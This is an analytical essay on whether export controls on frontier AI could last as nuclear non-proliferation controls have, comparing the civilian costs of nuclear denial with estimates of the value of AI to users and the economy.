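# The Civilian Cost of Restricting Frontier AI, Compared with Nuclear Controls

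## What do nuclear controls restrict, and what would AI controls restrict?

Governments have spent more than half a century trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling who can buy the materials and equipment for making them. These rules form a denial regime, under which suppliers withhold a technology from some states or people so that they cannot use it as a weapon. Politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies have asked whether something similar could work for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning that they have civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. But nuclear controls mainly affect one industry, while banks, laboratories and software companies all use the same few AI models. One objection to AI controls is therefore that withholding those models would cost far more, and that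 governments would not keep up such an expensive restriction for long.

### How nuclear denial works

Most reactors cannot run on natural uranium, and no bomb can use it, because only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the steps. Mills turn the ore into a powder, and a conversion plant turns the powder into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The gas is fed into centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier molecules move to the wall while the lighter ones collect near the centre. Each centrifuge passes its slightly enriched gas to the next.

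Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), and anything above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched. Weapons need at least 90 per cent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that reactor fuel is not itself a bomb threat because, at low enrichment, a chain reaction takes so much material that the weapon would be too big to deliver.

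An enrichment plant can produce either reactor fuel or uranium for a bomb. According to *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, one tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material. The amount of uranium in the machines shrinks as enrichment rises, so the final stage of enrichment to weapons grade takes comparatively little work. A country that can make its own reactor fuel has already done much of what it takes to make weapons-grade uranium. The other bomb material is plutonium, which reprocessing plants extract from spent reactor fuel. Suppliers therefore control enrichment and reprocessing plants more tightly than reactors.

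The main legal basis for nuclear controls is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), whose text is available from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other states make them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts inspections of all its nuclear material. No member may supply these other states with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless the material is covered by the inspections.

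In return, they are supposed to get the civilian technology. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article III requires inspections that avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. The drafters intended to restrict weapons without restricting civilian power, though how well suppliers kept their side of the bargain is disputed. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but it is now under strain. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the latest review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after deadlocks in 2015 and 2022.

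The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens the basic task to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare a plant's books with what the government has reported, then confirm that the material is there. They weigh and measure it, put seals and cameras on it so that nobody can move it unseen between visits, and take environmental samples, in which a trace of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activity, in most cases at 24 hours' notice. In 2024 the IAEA applied these safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites, a number that one inspectorate can cover.

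Exporting states coordinate what they sell through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose *Guidelines* contain two lists. The first covers items made especially for nuclear use: reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and nuclear material. It is called the "trigger list" because transferring any item on it triggers safeguards, as the Group explains in *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?* The second covers dual-use goods, including industrial equipment, materials and measuring instruments that ordinary manufacturers also buy.

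Suppliers added the dual-use list in 1991 and 1992. According to the Group, they did so because a treaty member had run a secret weapons programme, largely by buying uncontrolled dual-use goods and building trigger-list items with them (*Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*). The Group's guidelines bind exporters only once a government writes them into national law. In the United States, according to the NRC, the Department of Energy controls exports of nuclear know-how, the NRC controls nuclear equipment and material, and the Department of Commerce controls dual-use goods.

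### What governments can deny in AI

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The numbers are set during training, when a developer runs enormous quantities of data through thousands of specialised chips. The finished model also needs chips to run. It usually runs in a data centre that the developer owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet without receiving the file. A government can therefore withhold the chips, the weights, or access to the running model.

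The usual instrument is an export control, a legal requirement to get a government licence before supplying an item or technology to foreigners. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how American controls reached the three in that order. From October 2022 the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration controlled model weights for the first time, with a rule covering unpublished models trained using more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule gave eighteen close allies preferential access, restricted nearly all access for countries under arms embargo, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

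Access to models was the last thing to be restricted. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Until then, foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.

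*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and considers keeping training methods and data secret. It cites as a precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists. The closest multilateral precedent it cites for controlling a category of software is much more modest. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among supplier states, added "intrusion software" to its dual-use list.

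All of this concerns models whose developers keep the trained parameters private. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one of the largest, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Once a model's parameters are public, no supplier can refuse access to them, so a government can limit the model's use only by restricting the chips needed to run it.

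### The argument from civilian cost

Economists call a technology as widely useful as AI a general-purpose technology. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identified three features of such technologies: many sectors use them, they have a lot of room to improve, and they make research in those sectors more productive. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor, semiconductors and computers. Because of the effect on research, a country denied such a technology loses not only today's uses but also the inventions its own firms would have built on it, which a count of current users leaves out.

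With that definition in hand, the argument against nuclear-style denial of AI goes as follows.

1. Nuclear controls burden mainly one industry.
2. Frontier AI serves nearly every industry, along with science and everyday software.
3. Denying frontier AI therefore costs civilians more than denying nuclear technology does.
4. Denial that costs civilians a great deal erodes, because firms lobby against it, buyers find ways round it, allies resent it and governments relax it.
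5. Nuclear-style denial of frontier AI will therefore not last.

The two statements about who uses each technology are factual claims, and both are roughly right. The nuclear one needs a qualification, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list includes items used in general manufacturing, and centrifuges can produce isotopes for medicine.

The comparison of civilian costs is also factual, but it requires measurement and can't be inferred only from how widely AI is used. The costs depend on whom the rules shut out and what they can use instead. Civilians might lose less from refusing one AI model to a handful of states that have a good alternative than from refusing enrichment to every country that wants it, even though far more people use AI than use centrifuges.

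The claim that controls weaken over time when they place a heavy burden on civilians is a generalisation about how governments and firms behave. Past controls on other technologies can support or undermine it, but applied to AI it is a prediction, and so is the conclusion drawn from it. Most of the disagreement is about this claim and the conclusion, since hardly anyone disputes that AI has more users than enriched uranium.

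### Early statements of the contrast

In the first half of 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023) replied in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House. They argued that AI is general-purpose and that companies increasingly design it "for mass use across all segments of society", which makes it "the very opposite of nuclear weapons". They warned that rushing to control AI could itself do harm, but did not estimate how much. They opposed nuclear-style inspection more because software is difficult to contain than because of the harm containing it would do.

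In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list "is general purpose" first among the traits that AI has and nuclear weapons lack. Their main point was that regulators can separate peaceful from harmful uses more easily for nuclear technology than for AI. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. That, they wrote, is why the United States pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type, and agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors. No setting in an AI model separates peaceful from harmful work. A system that helps chemists synthesise new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear distinction is less clear than they suggest, since some research and naval reactors also run on highly enriched uranium, but inspectors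 can still check it with a measuring instrument, which they cannot do for AI.

Klyman and Piliero also came closer than Afina and Lewis to claiming that controls weaken when they deny people something valuable. They wrote that, with AI investment at a record high, the incentive to find loopholes in government controls was stronger than ever, and cited the chip designer Nvidia's repeated circumvention of American chip controls.

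*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy commonly object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. They also object that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, that people disagree about its dangers, and that it changes fast. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that nuclear history is still useful because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, helps identify policies that will fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it leaves open whether a denial regime for AI could last, given the civilian benefits it would block.

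Restrictions on AI chips and models should be compared with nuclear limits on fuel, enrichment plants and industrial equipment, because those are the nuclear controls that burden civilians. Critics often compare AI with nuclear weapons instead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did so in a talk at Stanford, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang said that a billion people have Nvidia's chips and that he recommends them to his family, but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, but he is right that they are widely used. His contrast with bombs still doesn't help compare how the two sets of controls affect civilians, who lose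 nothing when a government refuses to export a bomb.

### Two other objections: scarcity and copying

Writers who reject the nuclear model usually give several reasons at once. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Afina and Lewis make both points too, noting that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can find, while AI is software, which is hard to contain. Both are reasons to think that denying access to AI would not work. The argument from civilian cost is different because it would apply even if denial worked perfectly.

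The scarcity of advanced chips partly answers the objection that AI, unlike nuclear material, can be copied. The chips are physical, few firms can make them, and Klyman and Piliero themselves call them a finite input comparable to nuclear fuel. Several proposals in Hatz's review build on that comparison, but it has limits. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who note that chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The objection is strongest for open-weight models and stolen weights, and much weaker for a model that never leaves its developer's computers.

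The objection that models can be copied and the objection that civilians lose access also weaken each other. If anyone can get a copy of a restricted model, the restriction fails, but civilians lose little because they can get one too. They lose all use of the model when nobody can get a copy, which is also when the restriction works. Customers lost access in this way when Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, because they had only used them over the internet and had no copies to fall back on.

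## Did nuclear controls really cost civilians so little?

In the first few decades of nuclear power, few people would have assumed that civilians lost little when governments denied access to the technology. In the 1950s a senior American official predicted electricity almost too cheap to charge for, and in the 1970s the United States quarrelled with most of its allies over which parts of the technology they could have. Nuclear power now supplies a modest share of the world's energy, which makes it seem obvious that governments never had to weigh a large civilian benefit against the danger of the bomb. People who contrast nuclear controls with AI controls often assume this.

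### What planners expected in the 1940s and 1950s

In 1946 the State Department published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would run all dangerous activities, while governments and private firms could carry out safe ones under licence. The report considered and rejected banning atomic energy altogether. It said that enforcing a ban with inspectors all over the world "would overwhelm the capacity and the endurance of men" and would still provide no security.

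They reasoned partly that an agency that could only forbid things would attract the sort of men who had joined Prohibition enforcement squads, while one that also developed atomic energy could recruit ambitious people, as the airlines did. They concluded that only safeguards built around the civilian benefits could succeed. One of the first official plans for nuclear control therefore already contained a version of the argument from civilian cost, applied to nuclear technology itself.

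Their forecast of those benefits was modest. The report quotes a panel of scientists who saw no serious obstacle to producing about as much heat and power as the whole world then used. But the panel expected atomic power to supplement coal and oil rather than compete with them, and saw no scientific basis for hoping it could drive cars or aircraft. It thought atomic energy would probably be more valuable as a research tool, especially in medicine and biology, than as a source of electricity.

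In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter" and would know of great famines only from history. *Too Cheap to Meter*, the NRC's history of the phrase, reports that the electricity industry received it coolly. The president of a Cleveland power company called the idea a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Strauss was speaking for himself, and a former commissioner later recalled that nobody had taken the statement very seriously.

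More sober writers still thought a great deal was at stake. In *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, a paper for Congress, Tybout (1957) reported that American national income had grown 3.83 times and energy consumption 3.48 times between 1900 and 1950. He projected that by 2000 the world would use four to nine times as much energy as in 1952, and asked whether a fuel shortage would hold poorer countries back.

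Tybout converted the world's fuels into kilowatt-hours to add them up, on the working assumption that one could replace another. That assumption matters a good deal for how much a country loses by being denied reactors. Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, but a reactor is only one way of generating it, and a factory's motors run just as well on power from coal. A country without reactors can therefore still do everything that electricity makes possible, using power from other sources.

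### Article IV as a bargain

President Eisenhower offered to share the civilian benefits of nuclear technology in his *Atoms for Peace* address to the United Nations in December 1953 (Eisenhower Library text). He proposed that the main nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and other peaceful uses, with the special purpose of bringing electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world". That agency became the IAEA, but it never served as the world's main fuel supplier. Governments mostly supplied reactors and fuel to one another directly.

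This trade also spread the means of making bombs. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the American programme sped up other countries' plans for enrichment and reprocessing plants. From the 1950s, a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capability by the 1970s.

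The 1968 treaty turned the offer into an exchange. States that gave up the bomb could expect civilian technology under Article IV. The preamble, reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/140* (1970), even includes any technological by-products that the nuclear powers might get from developing explosives. At the time, some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear blasts. Several proposals for governing AI copy this exchange of restraint for access.

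Compensating people for a restriction reduces its net burden on them, provided they receive the compensation. Article IV is vague about what the compensation is and does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Many developing countries read its right to peaceful nuclear energy as covering every civilian process, including those two. Supplier governments have generally replied that a right to develop a technology does not oblige anyone in particular to sell it. The text supports both readings, and most later complaints about being denied technology stem from this disagreement.

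Access to civilian technology was also only one of the reasons states didn't build bombs. Robichaud gives much of the credit to security guarantees from the superpowers, the threat of sanctions or military force, and a growing norm against acquiring the weapons. A country under American military protection had a strong reason to comply even if it disliked the civilian side of the deal.

### The supply disputes of the 1970s

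In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, later reported that India had made the device with material from its civilian nuclear facilities. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters began meeting in London to agree on common rules. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

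Suppliers tightened the rules at a bad time for buyers, when demand for civilian nuclear technology was near its height. The 1973 oil embargo had just shown importing countries how vulnerable their dependence on foreign oil made them, and many were planning reactors to reduce that dependence.

Brazil was one of those buyers. It had ordered its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse and expected American fuel. But in 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, short of enrichment capacity, stopped taking new orders and made some foreign contracts conditional, including Brazil's. The following year Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed to supply up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. American officials objected strongly because Brazil had not joined the treaty and both kinds of plant can produce bomb material. West Germany refused to cancel the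 contract, though in 1977 it said it would license no more exports of reprocessing plants. Brazil got much less than it had paid for. The German enrichment process never worked commercially, and the first German reactor did not start up until 2000.

GAO warned in 1976 that the growing number of supplier countries would make multilateral controls "absolutely necessary". As Brazil's purchase illustrates, a supplier that refuses alone loses the sale, and the buyer still gets the plant.

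In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, hoping that other countries would do the same. He also kept the American embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. A US Department of Energy report to Congress listed deterring the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants among the main aims of American policy.

Japan and Western Europe thought they had much more to lose. An ordinary reactor uses less than one per cent of the energy in mined uranium. Reprocessing recovers leftover uranium as well as plutonium, and a breeder reactor, which makes more plutonium than it burns, could in principle draw dozens of times more energy from the same uranium. Governments with little domestic oil or uranium saw breeders as a route to energy independence. The United States had plenty of coal and uranium and could give up the idea without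 losing very much. The Japanese, French and West German governments certainly saw a peaceful purpose in reprocessing in 1977, although Klyman and Piliero write that it has none.

Japan had just finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai and needed American consent to run it, because the spent fuel had come from the United States. After months of argument, the Carter administration let the plant process up to 99 tonnes of the fuel over two years.

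The US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (*Public Law 95-242*) in 1978 to tighten export controls and to make the country a reliable supplier to states with sound non-proliferation policies. Buyers without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those with no American equipment. The president had to try to renegotiate existing agreements on stricter terms.

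Three years later, GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) reported that almost every major nation had criticised the American strategy, and that officials had not foreseen how widespread or stubborn the criticism would be. Attempts to renegotiate agreements had strained relations with some partners and were mostly unfinished. About 85 per cent of the export licences issued were for minor items and came on time, but the great majority of major exports, such as reactors and highly enriched uranium, were late.

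The Act also offered benefits to countries that cooperated, but although its restrictions took effect quickly, most of the benefits were not delivered. GAO found that the promised assurances of fuel supply had either not materialised or offered little incentive. An American offer to store other countries' spent fuel, so they would not need to reprocess it, had led to nothing in three years. Congress had not specifically funded a programme to help developing countries find alternatives to nuclear energy.

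Carter had meanwhile taken the argument about reprocessing to the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. According to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, it began in Washington in October 1977 with 40 countries and ended in Vienna in February 1980 with 66, after its eight working groups had held 134 meetings. Japan and the United Kingdom, both committed to reprocessing, chaired the working group on reprocessing. The organisers called the evaluation a technical study rather than a negotiation, and its results were not binding.

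The final conference declared that governments could reduce the danger of proliferation "without jeopardizing energy supplies or the development of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". This was close to what the Europeans and Japanese had argued all along, and it gave Carter no mandate for a general halt to reprocessing. Supporters of reprocessing quickly used the study in the United States. Hanrahan (1980) complained in a memo to the American nuclear regulators, *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, that many of these supporters had wrongly claimed that Washington agreed with the study's statements.

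Brazil, like Japan, was unhappy with the controls. Nogueira Batista (1979), who headed the Brazilian state nuclear company, told a conference in Bonn that reprocessing would very likely remain central to the controversy over peaceful nuclear power, whatever people now thought about reactor safety. CSIS's *Next steps after INFCE* judged that governments would find it hard to agree on strict conditions for releasing plutonium unless an international authority took the decisions. Governments never created one, and the United States made concessions instead. Successive presidents extended an exemption that let nuclear trade with European allies continue without the new terms, and a 1988 agreement gave Japan thirty years' advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel.

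### India's exclusion and the complaints of developing countries

India had no such support in Washington. It refused to join the treaty or open all its facilities to inspectors, so the 1978 Act ended American fuel supplies to the two reactors that General Electric had built at Tarapur, near Mumbai. France took over the supply in 1982. In 1992 the whole Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the American requirement that buyers open all their facilities to inspectors, and India lost access to most new foreign reactors and fuel.

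India had foreseen some of this and built its own reactors to run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. But it mined too little uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running at around half their capacity. Nuclear power then supplied about 2 per cent of the country's electricity, so with enough fuel it could have supplied roughly another 2 per cent. That loss mattered in a country with frequent power cuts, but it was small compared with the electricity India got from coal.

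In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Suppliers Group gave India a waiver. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, but separated its civilian plants from its military ones and opened the civilian ones to inspection. It could then buy uranium abroad, and within about four years its reactors were running at nearly 80 per cent of capacity. Uranium from new Indian mines also helped.

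The waiver did not bring the rapid growth that some of its supporters had forecast. India got only 3.2 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. A 2010 Indian law that made suppliers liable for accidents deterred American and French firms. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and never received a waiver, got 16.5 per cent from nuclear power in the same year, because China built reactors for it. The supplier rules alone do not explain the share of nuclear power in either country.

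Developing countries inside the treaty had a different grievance: a group of exporters was setting conditions that the treaty does not contain. The Non-Aligned Movement, the main grouping of developing states, has protested at successive review conferences against what it considers undue restrictions on exports for peaceful purposes. The Suppliers Group added more conditions in 2011, when it adopted stricter criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Indian waiver made the grievance worse, because a state that had refused the treaty and built bombs now had much the same access to reactors and fuel as states that had complied with it.

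It is hard to tell how much these countries lost. Their governments have a diplomatic reason to complain at conferences about being denied nuclear technology, and many of them never had the money or the electricity grid for a large reactor. The complaint is also partly about not being treated as equals, which no measure of lost electricity would capture.

### How much trade did the controls cost?

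There is no sound estimate of what nuclear controls cost civilians. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) could not determine how the 1978 Act had affected American exports. American companies won 86 per cent of reactor exports outside the communist world between 1970 and 1973, but less than half between 1974 and 1979. The controls can't simply be blamed for the drop, because most of it came before the Act, and in the same years foreign manufacturers, some using technology bought from American firms, took over their home markets and began to export.

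GAO found little evidence that the Act itself had lost American companies any sales, but it did find that earlier American policy had contributed to the loss of reactor orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977. GAO added in its 1981 report that American companies were at some disadvantage because foreign buyers expected trouble with licences, but it could not separate this effect from those of price, financing or reactor type.

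Lost American sales would be a poor measure of what civilians lost. When Brazil bought German reactors, Westinghouse lost an order, but Brazilians still stood to get their electricity. A better measure is the forgone benefit, the value that users lose after switching to the best substitute. For Brazil, that was the difference in value between an American reactor and a German one.

Few companies had much to lose, either. The US Export-Import Bank, a government agency that finances exports, had put almost $7 billion into reactor sales by 1980, all of it for Westinghouse and General Electric, according to the Multinational Monitor (1980), a magazine critical of big companies. Of the $4.3 billion that went to developing countries, South Korea received $2.4 billion and Taiwan $900 million. The Philippines received $640 million for a reactor that it finished but never switched on. Two exporters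 and a few customers make a much smaller lobby than the users of AI, which is now common in offices.

### Why the cost stayed bearable

The industry that the controls affected is still small relative to the world economy. Reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 9 per cent of the world's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). That share was about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s and fell because total electricity supply grew faster than nuclear output. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (2026), by Green, a critic of the industry, gives almost the same figures and counts 411 reactors operating in 31 countries in July 2026. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people consume.

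These figures alone can't settle the question, since an industry might be small because governments restricted it. But the controls probably don't explain most of the stagnation. The United States and France were not denied nuclear technology, yet both stopped ordering reactors for long periods. GAO noted that forecasts of nuclear capacity had been falling since 1973. The main obstacle was the high cost of building reactors, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima also put off voters and investors.

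Supplied fuel was the most important substitute. A country that wants nuclear electricity needs a reactor and a steady fuel supply, and it can buy both without owning an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Of the 31 countries with working reactors, 24 have no nuclear weapons, and only a few of those enrich uranium at home. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, then bought four South Korean reactors that now supply about a quarter of its electricity.

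Fuel from abroad is a worse substitute if the supplier might cut it off, as the United States did to India. In 1981, when the Department of Energy was building more enrichment capacity, GAO pointed out that a larger American plant would not ease foreign worries about American reliability. Competition from European and Soviet enrichers did more to ease them, and GAO expected a worldwide surplus by the mid-1980s. A buyer with several possible suppliers had less reason to build its own plant.

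The plants that suppliers refused to sell also turned out to be worth less than people had expected. GAO's *Implementation and Impact of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978* (1981) reported less demand for enrichment and reprocessing technology than officials had anticipated. Uranium then became cheap, which removed the main commercial reason to recycle it, and breeder reactors proved costly and unreliable. France closed its large breeder, Superphénix, in the late 1990s, and Japan gave up on its own, Monju, in 2016. The industry that Carter's opponents were defending mostly never developed, but nobody could have known that in 1977, when the dispute was about expected benefits.

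A country that was refused nuclear technology altogether could still generate electricity from coal, gas or dams, although burning coal kills people through air pollution and warms the climate.

Nuclear denial therefore did have a civilian cost, but on a smaller scale. All the pressures that critics predict for AI appeared in the 1970s. Companies complained about licences, Brazil found another supplier, allies resisted, and Washington made exceptions for Europe and Japan and eventually for India. The controls on selling enrichment and reprocessing plants survived, mainly because most buyers could do without such plants. Even India, which suppliers shut out for longer than almost anyone, lost only a few per cent of its electricity. Governments kept up nuclear denial for decades with losses on that scale, so the nuclear record doesn't show whether they could have done so if the losses had been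 much larger.

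## How much civilian benefit would be lost by restricting frontier AI?

Countries that suppliers shut out of nuclear technology lost fairly little electricity, because they could burn coal instead. The civilian loss from restricting AI likewise depends on how good the substitute is. Economists know roughly how many people use AI and have some estimates of what it is worth to them. They know much less about how much more people benefit from the best models than from the second best, and most of the loss depends on that difference.

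### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a December 2026 Bloomberg report. OpenAI reported 900 million in February and, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), more than a billion in July.

Microsoft estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 27.5 per cent in developed countries and 15.4 per cent in developing ones, and The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that the gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* counts someone who tried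 a chatbot once in the quarter as a user. Microsoft bases its estimate, which covers all companies' products, on anonymous data from its own software, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices.

The same method misses people who use AI inside other programs, such as office software. It is also least reliable for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). This makes it harder to estimate the civilian benefit lost to restrictions, because these are among the places that American export controls are most likely to affect.

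Surveys disagree widely on how many firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. At about the same time, three central banks and an Australian university surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and 69 per cent of businesses reported using it (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Much of the difference probably comes from which firms answered. Most American firms are tiny, and a large company can truthfully report using AI if a few of its staff use a chatbot.

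Most firms that have adopted AI don't yet depend on it much. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, which draws on a survey of American executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was widespread but shallow. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Such firms would lose little in the first month without it.

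### What chatbots are worth to consumers

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales are a poor measure of how much they would miss them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) therefore offered American users money to give up all such tools for a month. Each person accepted or refused one random amount between $1 and $500. Plotting the share who refused at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under that curve is the average value of a month's access.

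In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million American users. For comparison, the study cites an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raises the American total to $183 billion for July 2026, 58 per cent more than a year earlier. Value per user fell slightly after March, so the growth since then came from new users.

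Users vary widely around the average. Half would have given up every chatbot for a month for about $11, while 12 per cent refused even $500. Because the calculation stops at $500, it understates what the keenest users would lose. At the median, people who use AI regularly value it at about $37 a month more than people who use it rarely.

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often answer carelessly when the money is hypothetical. Respondents came from an online panel, which may not represent the population, though the researchers limited this problem by surveying only AI users and taking the number of users from another source. The researchers also left out company profits and any effect on science, addiction or skills.

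The survey is the best available evidence of what consumers gain, but it asked about losing every chatbot, and no export control so far has tried to take them all away. If a government denied people Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and they moved to Gemini, Google's, they would lose only whatever Claude was worth to them beyond Gemini. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued their tools. They also found that people who used several tools did not value them more than people who used one, which they suggest may mean that the tools are close substitutes. The evidence for this would be stronger if they had asked people to give up one tool and keep the others.

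### Productivity, data centres and science

If AI made a whole economy more productive, denying people access to it would also hurt those who never use a chatbot. Economists still disagree about whether it has. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks it is beginning to, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). In July he guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026). In an economy of roughly $33 trillion, that would be worth about $170 billion a year. This figure should not be added to the consumer estimate, because nearly half of the people in that survey used AI for work, so the two may overlap.

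Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that he saw no AI miracle. He calculated that the growth in output per worker in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers and equipment can't explain, and that this part was negative for 2026. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent rise in productivity mostly began before generative AI could have caused it.

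Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the consumer study, is more optimistic about the data. He pointed to revised figures showing 403,000 fewer new jobs than first reported, in a year that ended with 3.7 per cent economic growth, so fewer workers were producing more. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that the data are noisy, that spending on data centres could explain the growth, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. Imas had earlier found no gains in the national statistics, but in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* also took the revised figures as a sign of real gains.

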